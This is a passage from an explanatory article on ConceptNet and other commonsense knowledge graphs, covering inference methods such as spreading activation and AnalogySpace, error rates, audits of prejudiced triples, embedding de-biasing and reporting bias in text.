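The result is that ovens are for people, because "cook" changed its meaning partway through the chain. A chain can also fail when every word keeps its meaning. ConceptNet 2 inferred that fruit is sweet, and it also recorded that a lime is a fruit. A program that combines these concludes that limes are sweet, because it treats what is typical of fruit as true of all fruit. Letting specific facts override general ones would correct this error, but only because somebody happened to record that limes are sour.

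### Spreading activation

A program also has to find a useful chain among thousands of possible ones. The earliest method for ConceptNet was spreading activation, which psychologists had developed as a model of human memory. It works roughly like this:

1. Give the starting term a number, its activation.
2. Pass a share of that number to each neighbouring term. A typical formula for the share is *a* × *w* × *d*, where *a* is the sender's activation, *w* is the strength of the link and *d* is a decay factor below 1.
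3. Let a neighbour pass activation on only if its own total exceeds a threshold.
4. Stop after a set number of rounds and rank the terms by their totals.

A term reached by several routes receives activation from all of them. With a decay factor of 0.5 and links of strength 1, each two-step route to a term adds 0.25, so two such routes give it 0.5. Liu and Singh's function GetContext used this method to list the terms most relevant to "living room" or "go to bed". Programmers could set the strength of each relation for a particular task or switch some relations off, for example to get only what might happen next.

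Berger-Wolf and colleagues tried a version of the method on "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", a type of question from an intelligence test for young children. They started from "put sunscreen" and "summer" at once, and each term passed on a label showing where its activation came from. The first round activated 6,700 terms, and the labels from the two starting points met at three of them, "heat", "hot" and "fall". Two of the resulting paths lead from sunscreen to swimming and on to summer, one through "heat" and the other through "hot", and both are the beginnings of a good explanation. The third leads from sunscreen to fishing and then through "fall" to summer, but the graph uses "fall" both for the season and for dropping to the ground. The most active HasLastSubevent link in the first round was that cooking a meal ends with "season", in the sense of adding salt. In a second round,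 which started from the terms on the three paths, it was that climbing ends in a fall.

The graph therefore contained the knowledge needed for a good answer, but the link from swimming to sunscreen ranked thirtieth after the second round. The researchers assembled the explanation themselves by looking through the results relation by relation. A person who already knows the answer can do that, but a program would need a way to choose swimming over climbing.

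A path between two terms is also weak evidence, because almost everything in the graph is close to almost everything else. In the main connected part of version 4, two terms were on average 4.28 links apart. The most distant pair that Berger-Wolf and colleagues report, "anti-charm quark" and "double-breasted de fursac jacket", were only 16 links apart.

### AnalogySpace

The other early method is to guess missing facts about one thing from similar things. Timothy Chklovski's program Learner, from 2003, counted how many features two things shared and copied features from one to the other. If a cat and a dog are both pets with fur and a tail, and a dog has four legs, then a cat probably has four legs. *AnalogySpace*, by Speer, Havasi and Lieberman, turned this idea into a calculation on all of ConceptNet in 2008.

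They put the graph into a large table, or matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, such as "is part of a car". An entry is positive if the graph contains the assertion, negative if it contains a denial, and zero if it contains neither. The row for "steering wheel" might have +1 under "is part of a car" and −1 under "is alive". A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the matrix *A* into three smaller ones and keeps only the *k* strongest patterns:

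*A* ≈ *U*ₖ *Σ*ₖ *V*ₖᵀ

*U*ₖ gives each concept a score on each pattern, *V*ₖ does the same for each feature, and *Σ*ₖ holds the strength of each pattern. Multiplying the three together gives an approximation of the original table, and the guesses are the positive numbers that replace some of its zeros.

A small example with invented data shows how this happens when the calculation keeps one pattern. Each cell gives the original entry, then the calculated value.

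| | Is a pet | Has fur | Has a tail | Has four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 → 1.16 | 1 → 0.86 | 1 → 1.16 | 1 → 0.46 |
| Cat | 1 → 1.01 | 1 → 0.75 | 1 → 1.01 | 0 → 0.40 |
| Goldfish | 1 → 0.74 | 0 → 0.55 | 1 → 0.74 | 0 → 0.29 |

Cats score 0.59 on the pattern and four legs scores 0.68 (with the pattern's strength already included). The product is about 0.40, so the program correctly guesses that cats have four legs. It gives an even higher score to goldfish having fur, because goldfish share two features with animals that do. If a volunteer had entered that goldfish have no fur, the −1 would only reduce this score to about 0.33, since a single pattern cannot represent the exception. The calculation also treats a zero as halfway between true and false, although it means that nobody has entered anything.

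Speer and colleagues kept 50 patterns, so the real system could make much finer distinctions. They used each assertion's score instead of 1, left out concepts with fewer than four assertions, and scaled the rows so that "person" and other well-covered concepts didn't dominate. The strongest pattern separated things people want, such as love and vacations, from things they don't, such as slavery and losing their keys. Given "knife, fork, spoon", the system added "plate" and "chopsticks" and could list shared features such as "found in the kitchen". The method also gave low scores to some assertions already in the graph, including "Books taste good".

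To test the guesses, the developers asked 40 students and recent graduates to rate 60 sentences each. A quarter of the sentences came from volunteers, a quarter from AnalogySpace, and a quarter from an older method that analysed each relation separately. The rest were random combinations. A rating of "generally true" scored 2 points, "sometimes true" scored 1, "don't know" or a matter of opinion scored 0, and any other answer scored −1.

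| Source of the sentence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1.32 |
| AnalogySpace | 1.03 |
| Separate analysis of each relation | 0.88 |
| Random combinations | −0.64 |

AnalogySpace scored 87.5 and the older method 78.1 on a scale adjusted for each rater, with random sentences at 0 and volunteers' sentences at 100. The difference was statistically significant, but its plausible range ran from 1 to nearly 18 points. The test also favoured the guesses the program was most confident about, so it gives little idea of the quality of its other guesses.

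This makes AnalogySpace well suited to suggesting facts for a person to check. Its developers' website showed its guesses to volunteers, who could reject wrong ones, such as that a goldfish is furry. It did worse at answering questions by itself. When other researchers used it on the sunscreen question, the answers with large weights included cooking and striking a match.

### Are triples too weak?

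Davis and Marcus conclude that crowdsourcing facts in this form produces "a bit of mess". William Woods made many of the same complaints in a 1975 paper about an earlier generation of networks, whose links also had no precise meaning. Davis and Marcus think specialists could repair ConceptNet afterwards, but only at enormous cost, and they doubt that volunteers could learn to make the necessary distinctions. Chaudhri and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, likewise call ConceptNet's triples "awkward, or insufficiently expressive" for general-purpose knowledge. They want languages that can express rules, uncertainty and causes, and they want each piece of knowledge to come with the context in which it applies.

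ConceptNet's builders chose the looser format on purpose. In the paper on version 5.5, Speer and colleagues argued that ambiguous terms are easy to match with text because text is ambiguous too. A program that reads "lead" in a sentence can look it up immediately, whereas to use Cyc, which has a richer logical language, it must first work out exactly what every word means. Liu and Singh argued that much human thinking is loose association rather than careful deduction, and that ConceptNet was for the loose kind, such as working out the topic of a conversation or deciding whether "chips" means food or electronics.

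This is a good defence for tasks that only need related terms, where it hardly matters whether every restaurant satisfies hunger or who gets the money. It doesn't help with tasks that need a conclusion, such as whether this drake will lay eggs. In those tasks the program has to resolve the ambiguity when it uses the fact, and the triple no longer contains the information that would help. A richer language doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", and they acknowledge that existing formal theories have no good way to tell such uses apart.

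A more recent proposal is to write the links in ordinary language. Han and Lai (2026), in *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations*, argue that fixed labels became standard because older programs needed a limited set of categories to calculate with. Language models read text, and people who use graphs with them often turn the triples back into sentences first. Han and Lai also doubt that a longer list of labels would be enough. Friendships, for example, differ in length, closeness and what the friends owe each other, and many relationships fall between two categories. A score on the link doesn't capture these differences.

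They would still keep a small set of general labels, because a language model can't read an entire graph at once and a program needs a way to find the relevant part. Each link would have a label for searching and a description for the details. The link between "fork" and "eating" might keep the label UsedFor and add that one person holds one table fork to eat solid food, mainly in places where people don't use chopsticks or their hands. The labels would also help avoid a problem with earlier programs such as ReVerb, which the ConceptNet developers dropped. These programs copied the wording of relations from web pages, and the phrases varied too much to be useful.

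Descriptions could hold most of what triples leave out, including the number of forks, the exceptions and the additional participants, but somebody has to supply those details. Version 4 of ConceptNet already stored a volunteer's original sentence with many of its assertions, and "A net is used for catching fish" contains no more detail than the triple, because people leave out the obvious when they write sentences too. Han and Lai expect language models to write the descriptions, so some of the added detail may come from what the model learned in training. Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that programs would draw better conclusions from a graph with descriptions.

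## False, vague and prejudiced assertions

Adding detail to a link helps only if the link is correct, and nobody checks ConceptNet's assertions individually before they enter the graph. To estimate how many are wrong, researchers ask people to judge a random sample.

### What people made of random samples

Speer and Havasi published the builders' main test of ConceptNet in 2012, in *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5*. They collected 81 responses covering 1,888 random statements. The answer was "don't know" for 695 of these (37 per cent), which left 1,193 ratings. That is a large share for facts that everyone supposedly knows, although by then the graph also held material from dictionaries and other reference works.

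Of these, 516 concerned the older volunteer data. Raters called 300 of the statements true (58 per cent), 117 sometimes true (23 per cent) and 84 false or nonsense (16 per cent). The other 15 were presumably too vague to judge. Given the sample size, the real share of false and nonsensical statements probably lies between 13 and 20 per cent. Data from the game Verbosity was much worse, with 51 of 141 statements false (36 per cent). That sample is small, but even the low end of its plausible range, about 28 per cent, is well above the high end for the volunteer data.

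These rates matter most when a program follows several links in a row. The chance that two of the volunteers' assertions, picked at random, are both true without qualification is about one in three (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

A later test gave a better result. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020) compares several commonsense graphs, using 3,000 random triples from each. Paid online workers judged each triple. Marking it always true or likely counted as accepting it, and marking it far-fetched, never true or invalid counted as rejecting it. Workers could also mark a triple as unclear. For the commonsense part of ConceptNet, they accepted 88.6 per cent of triples and rejected 7.5 per cent.

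| Assertions | Number judged | Accepted, wholly or with reservations | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older volunteer data, 2012 | 516 | 81% | 16% |
| Verbosity, 2012 | 141 | Not given here | 36% |
| ConceptNet's commonsense part, 2020 | 3,000 | 89% | 7.5% |
| TransOMCS, 2020 | 3,000 | 42% | 53% |

The two tests used different raters, different answer options and different parts of the graph, so the rise from 81 to 89 per cent doesn't show that ConceptNet got cleaner. It may have done, since the developers removed some bad data between the tests.

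Everyday facts are also harder to check than encyclopedic ones. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes 38 million triples that a language model wrote, mostly about particular people, places and things. A person compared 200 of them with web pages and found 94.5 per cent true and 2 per cent false. Few web pages confirm that a net is for catching fish, so people judging commonsense triples usually have to rely on their own opinions, which differ.

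A graph can have a high acceptance rate without being useful. ConceptNet's triple (learn, RelatedTo, erudition) can hardly be false, because RelatedTo means only that the two concepts are connected in some way. Replacing every specific relation with a vague one would be the easiest way to raise a graph's accuracy, but it would make the graph less useful.

### How wrong assertions get in

Volunteers typed in some of the errors. A few entered jokes or random letters, and others entered opinions as if everyone held them. Some seem to have misunderstood what they were supposed to enter.

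Verbosity's errors come from hints that help the partner without being true. A player who has to get a partner to say "net" might complete the template "it is a kind of ..." with "tennis", and the partner may well guess correctly. That guess then counts as support for (net, IsA, tennis), although it shows only that people associate the two words.

A program can also turn a sound sentence into a false triple. Version 3, for example, filed "Babies are fun" under IsA. According to ConceptNet's changelog, bugs in the program that reads Wiktionary for a while produced links that showed words as derived from vaguely related terms in other languages. The developers removed these links when they fixed the bugs.

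Extraction from ordinary text produces the most errors. Web pages contain rumours, fiction, jokes and reports of one-off events, and a program that copies only the subject, verb and object loses the "if" or "in the film" that came before them. This probably explains why the developers couldn't filter ReVerb's output well enough to keep it. TransOMCS, in the table above, is a later graph mined from text using patterns learned from Open Mind data. Workers rejected more than half of its triples.

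### What weights and blocklists can do

Weights help with errors that nobody else repeats. If 22 people independently enter that telephones are for communicating, the assertion is very unlikely to be a prank. But an assertion with one supporter could be a prank or a fact that only one person thought to type, and either way a single Open Mind sentence usually gets a weight of 1.0. A strict threshold would therefore discard a lot of good data. Weights help even less with Verbosity, because they come from a score whose meaning isn't clear.

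The developers also filter the data by hand and by rule. Besides the filters for Verbosity, they excluded a few particularly unhelpful Open Mind contributors and topic areas, according to the announcement of version 5.8. They could do this only because each edge comes with a record of who supplied it. They also keep a blocklist of individual bad edges that the build should leave out. Such lists are fragile, and removing the lemmatizer broke some of the developers' filters.

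A newer way to filter triples is to ask a language model. *Less is More* (2025) has one score each triple in a graph from 0 to 1. A score up to 0.3 means the triple is wrong or meaningless, 0.4 to 0.6 means it has some relevance but is vague or slightly inaccurate, and 0.9 or more means it is accurate, specific and informative. Unlike weights, these scores can separate vague triples from false ones. But the model has to consider five criteria, none of which concerns prejudice: accuracy, relevance, specificity, logical coherence, and whether the relation suits the two terms.

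Weights are least effective against prejudice. Counting supporters helps filter out mistakes because people rarely make the same mistake independently, but many people share the same stereotypes. If twenty volunteers type the same insult about lawyers, its weight goes up.

### Measuring prejudice in a graph

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe *Lawyers are Dishonest?* as the first study of bias in large commonsense knowledge bases. The title comes from a triple in ConceptNet, (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). They also found (church, UsedFor, brain washing) and an obscene use for "lady". They compared ConceptNet with GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences taken from websites, and found "Lawyers are registered menace to society" in the latter.

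Commonsense knowledge bases can harm groups through overgeneralization or disparity. Overgeneralization means unfairly attributing a good or bad characteristic to all members of a group. Disparity means treating groups unequally, either by including many more statements about one group than another or by describing one much more negatively or positively.

To measure overgeneralization, they take all the statements *S*ₜ about a target group *t* and count how many are negative and how many positive:

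*O*⁻(*t*) = 100 × (number of negative statements in *S*ₜ) / (number of statements in *S*ₜ)

*O*⁺(*t*) = 100 × (number of positive statements in *S*ₜ) / (number of statements in *S*ₜ)

They call the first kind of bias prejudice and the second favouritism. Disparity is the variance across all the groups, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They calculate it once for the number of statements and again for each overgeneralization score:

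*D*ᵣ = average of (|*S*ₜ| − mean of |*S*ₜ|)²

*D*ₒ = average of (*O*(*t*) − mean of *O*(*t*))²

Suppose a graph has 200 statements about lawyers, 10 of them negative, and 50 about nurses, one of them negative. Then *O*⁻ is 5 for lawyers and 2 for nurses. The mean number of statements is 125 and each group is 75 away from it, so *D*ᵣ is 75² = 5,625. The mean of *O*⁻ is 3.5 and each group is 1.5 away from it, so *D*ₒ for prejudice is 1.5² = 2.25.

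The main study used 329 target words in four categories: origin, gender, religion and profession. Of these, 321 came from an existing test of stereotypes in language models, and the rest were words the test lacked, such as "Armenian". More than 100,000 triples in ConceptNet 5.7 and about 30,000 sentences in GenericsKB contained at least one of the words.

A program turned each triple into a sentence, so (American, IsA, citizen of America) became "American is a citizen of America". Two other programs then labelled the sentence as positive, negative or neutral. A rule-based tool judged sentiment, the overall emotional tone of a text, and a tool based on a language model judged "regard", how the sentence makes people see the person in it. "X was happy to get out of prison" has a cheerful tone but makes X look bad. The researchers hid the group's name from both programs because the programs might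 themselves be biased.

### What the audit found

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Highest share of positive sentiment for any group | 30% | 80% |
| Highest share of negative regard for any group | 17% | 100% |
| Variance in number of statements | 141,538 | 238,277 |
| Variance in negative regard | 8.74 | 238 |

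About 4,600 triples in ConceptNet were polarized by sentiment and 3,600 by regard. Statements about Muslims and politicians were often negative, while those about teachers and CEOs were often positive. Psychologists and British people had many statements of both kinds.

The variance in the number of statements per group corresponds to a standard deviation of about 376 for ConceptNet. The average was only a little over 300 triples, so some groups had thousands and others almost none. This unevenness also makes the highest percentages in the table less alarming than they look. If GenericsKB has only two or three sentences about a group, a couple of unpleasant ones are enough to reach 100 per cent, because the formula makes no allowance for small numbers.

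Press coverage tended to treat the two resources as one. *‘That’s Just Common Sense’* (Gruet, 2022), an article from the researchers' own university, has a headline reporting bias in "up to 38.6%" of the facts that AI uses. That figure applies only to GenericsKB's sentences about the 329 target words. ConceptNet's figure is about a tenth as large, probably in part because of its many dictionary links, which contain little for the classifiers to detect.

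### How far to trust the classifiers

Mehrabi and colleagues checked both programs against paid workers, who labelled 3,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 1,500 from GenericsKB as showing favouritism, prejudice or neither. The sentiment program agreed with the workers on 83 per cent of the ConceptNet statements, and the regard program on 75 per cent. Because a program can score well on agreement by calling nearly everything neutral, recall and precision are more useful measures here. Recall is the share of the statements people called prejudiced that the program also found. Precision is the share of the statements the program flagged that people also called prejudiced.

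| Method, on ConceptNet | Recall for prejudice | Precision for prejudice | Recall for favouritism | Precision for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | 70% | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 26% | 53% | 38% | 53% |
| List of biased words | 11% | 47% | 20% | 56% |

So people did not see prejudice in about two-thirds of the statements that the regard program flagged as prejudiced, while the sentiment program missed nearly three-quarters of the statements that people did consider prejudiced. Dividing precision by recall gives the number of statements that people called prejudiced for each one that the program flagged, which is about 0.5 for regard and 2 for sentiment. On this sample, the regard program therefore flagged about twice as many statements as people did, and the sentiment program about half as many.

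The same correction can't safely be applied to the overall figures of 3.4 and 4.5 per cent, because the labelled statements evidently weren't typical of the graph. The regard program disagreed with people on a quarter of them. For that to happen with the precision and recall in the table, it must have flagged at least a fifth of the sample, far more than the 3.4 per cent it flagged overall.

Raters didn't agree with each other very well either. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB. The wording of the triples may partly explain the disagreement. It is hard to tell whether "lawyer is related to dishonest" is an accusation, a remark about an accusation or a link between two words that appear together.

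Tone is also only a stand-in for prejudice. *StereoDetect* (2025) treats stereotypes and bias as separate concepts that need separate data. A hypothetical triple such as (woman, CapableOf, sew) is a stereotype if the graph has nothing similar for men, but its tone is neutral, so neither program would be likely to flag it. Conversely, a true sentence about doctors and disease might count as negative because disease is unpleasant. The audit shows that ConceptNet contains prejudiced triples, some of them vile, and that it uses strong language about groups far less than GenericsKB does, but it doesn't give a reliable count of the prejudiced triples.

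The researchers also applied a strict standard, under which the ideal set of statements about any group would contain neither favourable nor unfavourable generalizations. They read "lawyers are dishonest" as a claim about every lawyer. A volunteer who meant it only as a default, like "birds fly", would have a weak defence, because a program that applies the default to a particular lawyer, with no evidence about that person, is doing what people object to in a stereotype.

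### Retraining a model on the cleaned graph

ConceptNet's prejudiced triples matter more because researchers use it to train other systems, among them COMET, a language model that learns from the triples and writes new ones. Mehrabi and colleagues gave COMET each of their target words with each of 34 relations and kept the ten best answers for each pair, about 112,000 statements. These included (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). For religions, about a quarter of the statements had negative regard. For some religious groups, up to 60 per cent of the output of a story-writing model that also drew on ConceptNet was negative.

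As a simple remedy, they then ran ConceptNet's triples through both programs, removed every triple that either labelled positive or negative, and retrained COMET on the rest.

| | Original COMET | Retrained COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Variance between groups, sentiment | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Variance between groups, regard | 63.2 | 56.7 |
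| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality according to people | 55.8 | 49.9 |

People who rated 3,000 of the generated triples found the retrained model's output somewhat more neutral, but judged fewer of its triples valid. On the researchers' automatic measures, the filter hardly changed how much of the output was neutral, though it narrowed the gap between groups on regard.

The small effect suggests that most of the prejudice in COMET's output didn't come from the triples that the filter removed. By sentiment, about 37 per cent of the original model's statements were positive or negative, compared with 4.5 per cent in the graph. Pei Zhou, one of the researchers, told Gruet that models tend to amplify biased data. That may be part of the explanation, but there are at least two others. COMET started out as a general language model, already trained on a great deal of text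 that included stereotypes. The test also made it complete every relation for every group, including statements about what Mexicans cause, and neutral answers are harder to give for Causes and Desires than for RelatedTo.

Quality probably fell because the filter removed triples for having a positive or negative tone, whether or not they were unfair to anyone, and much of common sense is about what people enjoy or dread. Jay Pujara, another of the researchers, would rather correct biased data than discard it, but the team had no method for correcting it.

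### De-biasing the embeddings

ConceptNet's builders had started on the problem four years earlier, with their word embeddings, called Numberbatch. They compute these by combining the graph with word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets of embeddings that other groups made from large amounts of text. Embeddings made this way pick up prejudices from the text. The announcement of ConceptNet's April 2017 version gives an example from Speer's own work. A program for judging restaurant reviews kept ranking Mexican restaurants lower, although their reviews were no worse. "Mexican" often appears near "illegal" on the web, so its embedding was close to those of negative words.

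The method for removing such associations came from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, who worked on gender. It starts from the difference between the lists of numbers for "he" and "she", which gives a direction *g* that represents gender. A word's gender bias is how far it points along that direction, *w* · *g*, with *g* scaled to length 1. Removing the bias means subtracting that part:

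*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

In an invented example with lists of two numbers, "he" is (0.6, 0.5), "she" is (−0.6, 0.5) and "programmer" is (0.3, 0.9). "He" and "she" differ only in the first number, so *g* is (1, 0). Before the change, the product of "programmer" with "he" is 0.63 and with "she" is 0.27. Afterwards "programmer" is (0, 0.9), and both products are 0.45.

If a program did this to every word, it would no longer know that an aunt is a woman. Numberbatch therefore uses three steps:

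1. Sort words by whether a gender distinction is appropriate, using examples that people have judged. "Mother" and "father" should keep theirs, but "homemaker" and "programmer" should not.
2. Adjust the words in the inappropriate group so that the distinction comes out at zero.
3. Test the result on words that were not used to find the bias.

The developers had no such examples for race, ethnicity and religion, so they weakened the connection between words for groups of people and words with a positive or negative tone. To check the result, they took a list of words such as "criminal" and "genius", found the group most strongly associated with each, and measured how far that group's association was above the average. Even random differences between groups would give a score above zero, so Speer didn't regard the scale as final.

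ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, from July 2017, describes a more concrete test. Speer trained a simple program to tell positive words from negative ones by their embeddings. With GloVe embeddings, it classified 95 per cent of new words correctly. It also scored "Let's go get Italian food" at 2.04 and "Let's go get Mexican food" at 0.39, and "My name is Emily" at 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" at −0.47. Speer then scored lists of first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. The F-value in the table compares the differences between the four groups with those within them, and would be around 1 if the group made no difference.

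| Embeddings | Accuracy on new words | F-value for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| Numberbatch, April 2017 | 97.5% | 3.8 |

An F-value of 3.8 would still arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, and Speer acknowledged that the problem had shrunk but not gone away. The post also concludes that there is no trade-off, since accuracy rose as bias fell, but the comparison can't show this because Numberbatch differs from the other two in more ways than the de-biasing. The April announcement has a fairer comparison, between Numberbatch with and without de-biasing. De-biasing lowered scores on tests of word meaning by about 1 per cent, which was well within the margin of error.

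Outside evidence is mixed. In 2019, two other researchers trained a similar program to judge tone and measured how evenly it spread negative predictions over words for nationalities and religions. Numberbatch did better than GloVe and word2vec, according to an August report from ConceptNet. But other researchers found that methods that define gender bias by a single direction mostly hide it. Words on the "female" side still cluster together after the adjustment, and a program can use this to recover much of the original bias.

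None of this touched the graph. De-biasing changes the numbers that stand for "lawyer" and leaves (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) where it was.

### Slurs without their warnings

The main clean-up of the graph itself came with version 5.8 in May 2020, which filtered out slurs that had been imported from Wiktionary without the dictionary's warnings. Links containing these slurs had affected both people's searches and Numberbatch, which was trained on them.

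The filter relies on Wiktionary's labels and skips only the labelled meaning, so a word with one offensive sense can keep its others. Where the labels were inconsistent, the developers used the blocklist. Speer checked many of the words, but not all, and could check them properly only in English, although most of ConceptNet's vocabulary is in other languages.

The filter addresses slurs from the dictionary but does little about volunteers' prejudices, since nobody labels Open Mind sentences as offensive. A triple like (church, UsedFor, brain washing) would stay unless somebody put it on the blocklist. Mehrabi and colleagues examined version 5.7, so their figures don't show whether 5.8 is better.

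Many users don't have the cleaned version, because the ready-made file that PyKEEN loads is still version 5.7. A researcher who trains a model on that file also trains it on the slurs.

### Audits since 2021

There seems to be no newer audit of ConceptNet itself, and attention has moved to language models. *Im not Racist but* (2023) applies the two measures, overgeneralization and disparity, to what a language model has learned about different groups. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) compares stereotypes across several models and languages. These audits are relevant because language models now generate some commonsense graphs, but they can't establish how many of the triples that volunteers typed twenty years ago are prejudiced.

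Instead of deleting such triples, a knowledge base could mark them as stereotypes. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, posted in 2025 but written much earlier, argues for making stereotypes explicit, because otherwise they stay hidden among the ordinary facts. This argument has some merit, since knowing that people joke about dishonest lawyers is part of common sense, and a program without that knowledge would miss the point of the jokes. The graph would then need to mark the link between lawyers and dishonesty as something people believe or joke about. ConceptNet has no relation for that, and its source records identify who entered a statement but not whether that person was reporting a prejudice or sharing it.

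## What the graphs leave out

A graph in which every triple was true and fair could still lack a fact that a program needs. A resource's coverage is the share it contains of the facts needed for some purpose. To measure it, a researcher has to know how many such facts there are, and nobody knows that for common sense as a whole. Minsky's figure of 30 or 60 million was a guess. Researchers therefore take a smaller list made by someone else and check how much of it the graph contains.

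*Advanced Semantics for Commonsense Knowledge Extraction* (2020) compares Ascent, a graph built to hold commonsense knowledge, with CSLB, a dataset in which people listed the features of everyday things. The test checked whether the top five parts listed for each thing appeared among the graph's highest-ranked assertions. Ascent's top five assertions included 27 per cent of these parts, and its top twenty included 53 per cent. The figures were 13 and 35 per cent for hasPartKB, a graph that holds only parts, and 29 and 51 per cent for RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with no list of facts. The parts of ordinary objects are about the easiest everyday facts to list, yet Ascent's top twenty assertions still missed almost half of them.

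### What the edge counts contain

Builders more often report the number of edges, which measures something else. In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues sorted the relations of twenty resources by hand into thirteen kinds of knowledge, which they call dimensions, and counted the edges of each kind in seven of the resources. Their counts for three of the seven are given below in thousands. The ConceptNet column covers the English part of the graph.

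| Kind of knowledge | Main ConceptNet relations | ConceptNet | ATOMIC | WebChild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified links | RelatedTo, HasContext | 1,969 | – | 291 |
| Word forms | FormOf, DerivedFrom | 704 | – | – |
| Similarity | Synonym, SimilarTo | 255 | – | 343 |
| Kinds | IsA, MannerOf | 244 | – | 783 |
| Time and cause | Causes, HasPrerequisite, HasSubevent | 71 | 346 | 2,135 |
| Use and ability | UsedFor, CapableOf | 69 | – | 2,843 |
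| Place | AtLocation, LocatedNear | 28 | – | 660 |
| Difference | Antonym, DistinctFrom | 22 | – | – |
| Wishes and goals | Desires, MotivatedByGoal | 20 | 244 | – |
| Parts | PartOf, HasA, MadeOf | 19 | – | 5,752 |
| Qualities | HasProperty | 9 | 143 | 6,510 |
| Creation | CreatedBy | 0.3 | – | – |
| Comparison | None | – | – | 813 |

ConceptNet's column adds up to about 3.4 million English edges, most of them RelatedTo. Causes and HasPrerequisite share 71,000 edges with the relations for the steps of an event, so together they make up at most 2 per cent of the total. CapableOf, which shares 69,000 edges with UsedFor, also makes up at most 2 per cent. For every edge about time or cause, there are about 28 edges that leave the relation unspecified. The English total is therefore no better a measure of common sense than the 21 million edges of the whole graph. The shortage of specific relations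 is worse for anything out of the ordinary because, as Speer and colleagues noted, these relations mostly connect common words.

In the other two columns, ATOMIC has about 730,000 edges, all about what people want, what they are like, and what happens before and after an event. WebChild has about 20 million, spread over nine of the thirteen categories, and is the only one that records comparisons, such as that a lion is larger than a hyena. But a program extracted WebChild from web pages, and Ilievski and colleagues warn that it has many duplicates and a lot of noise.

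They also measured the overlap between pairs of resources by dividing the number of triples both contain by the number that appear in either. Two nearly complete resources would contain mostly the same triples. The highest overlap, between Roget's thesaurus and WordNet, was 3.9 per cent. ConceptNet and the commonsense part of Wikidata, a graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, shared 0.08 per cent. Of Wikidata's roughly 2,000 statements about what things are for, 14 were also in ConceptNet.

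These figures exaggerate the gaps, because the comparison only finds triples whose terms have the same label. If one resource gives "eating" as a use of food and another gives "nourishment", the program finds no match. The measure also gives a lower score when the resources differ in size. ConceptNet imports WordNet, yet the two share only 2.6 per cent by this method. Still, 14 in 2,000 is so low that different wording is unlikely to be the only cause.

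### Why the obvious is missing from text

The missing facts are hard to find in ordinary text, even though there is so much of it, because people write down what is worth mentioning. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme call the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias."

"Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used Google's counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text to show that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" is about fifteen times as frequent as "was on time". Phrases like "my eyes" and "her eye" outnumber the equivalent phrases for the spleen by nearly 400 to 1, although almost everyone has both. A program that treated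 frequency as evidence would conclude that murder is more common than breathing and that spleens are rare.

Official statistics record how many travel accidents happen, so those counts can be compared with how often text mentions such accidents. The last column below divides the mentions by the crashes. The mentions come from text about any year and any country, while the crashes are only those in the United States in 2006, so the ratios are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

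| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, but people write about plane crashes more than twice as often.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to people's preference for interesting topics and partly to their habit of leaving out the obvious, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a principle of conversation. People don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it". Some facts may never appear because children learn them before they can talk. These include that a solid object keeps its shape, that you can't grab something out of reach, and that people can't walk through walls. Hand-built systems can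 have the same bias. Lenat told a story that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its knowledge base from that period was.

How often a claim is extracted doesn't help much in judging its quality. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. When people judged 480 of Knext's claims, those found at least twice were better than those found once, but further repetition made little difference.

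There are ways around the problem. People reveal what they take for granted in sentences about something else:

- "Both my legs hurt" suggests that a person normally has two legs.
- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break.
- "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day.
- "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them.

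These constructions are harder to use than they look. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" shows only that pencils aren't always blue. And even when they mention a plane only in passing, people write "plane that crashed" far more often than "plane that landed".

Language models inherit part of this reporting bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi found that the models of the time were better than simple counts at estimating the likelihood of common actions that people rarely mention, because they could generalize from similar cases. But the models also overestimated the likelihood of very rare events, exaggerating a bias already present in their training text.

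### Harvesting the web anyway

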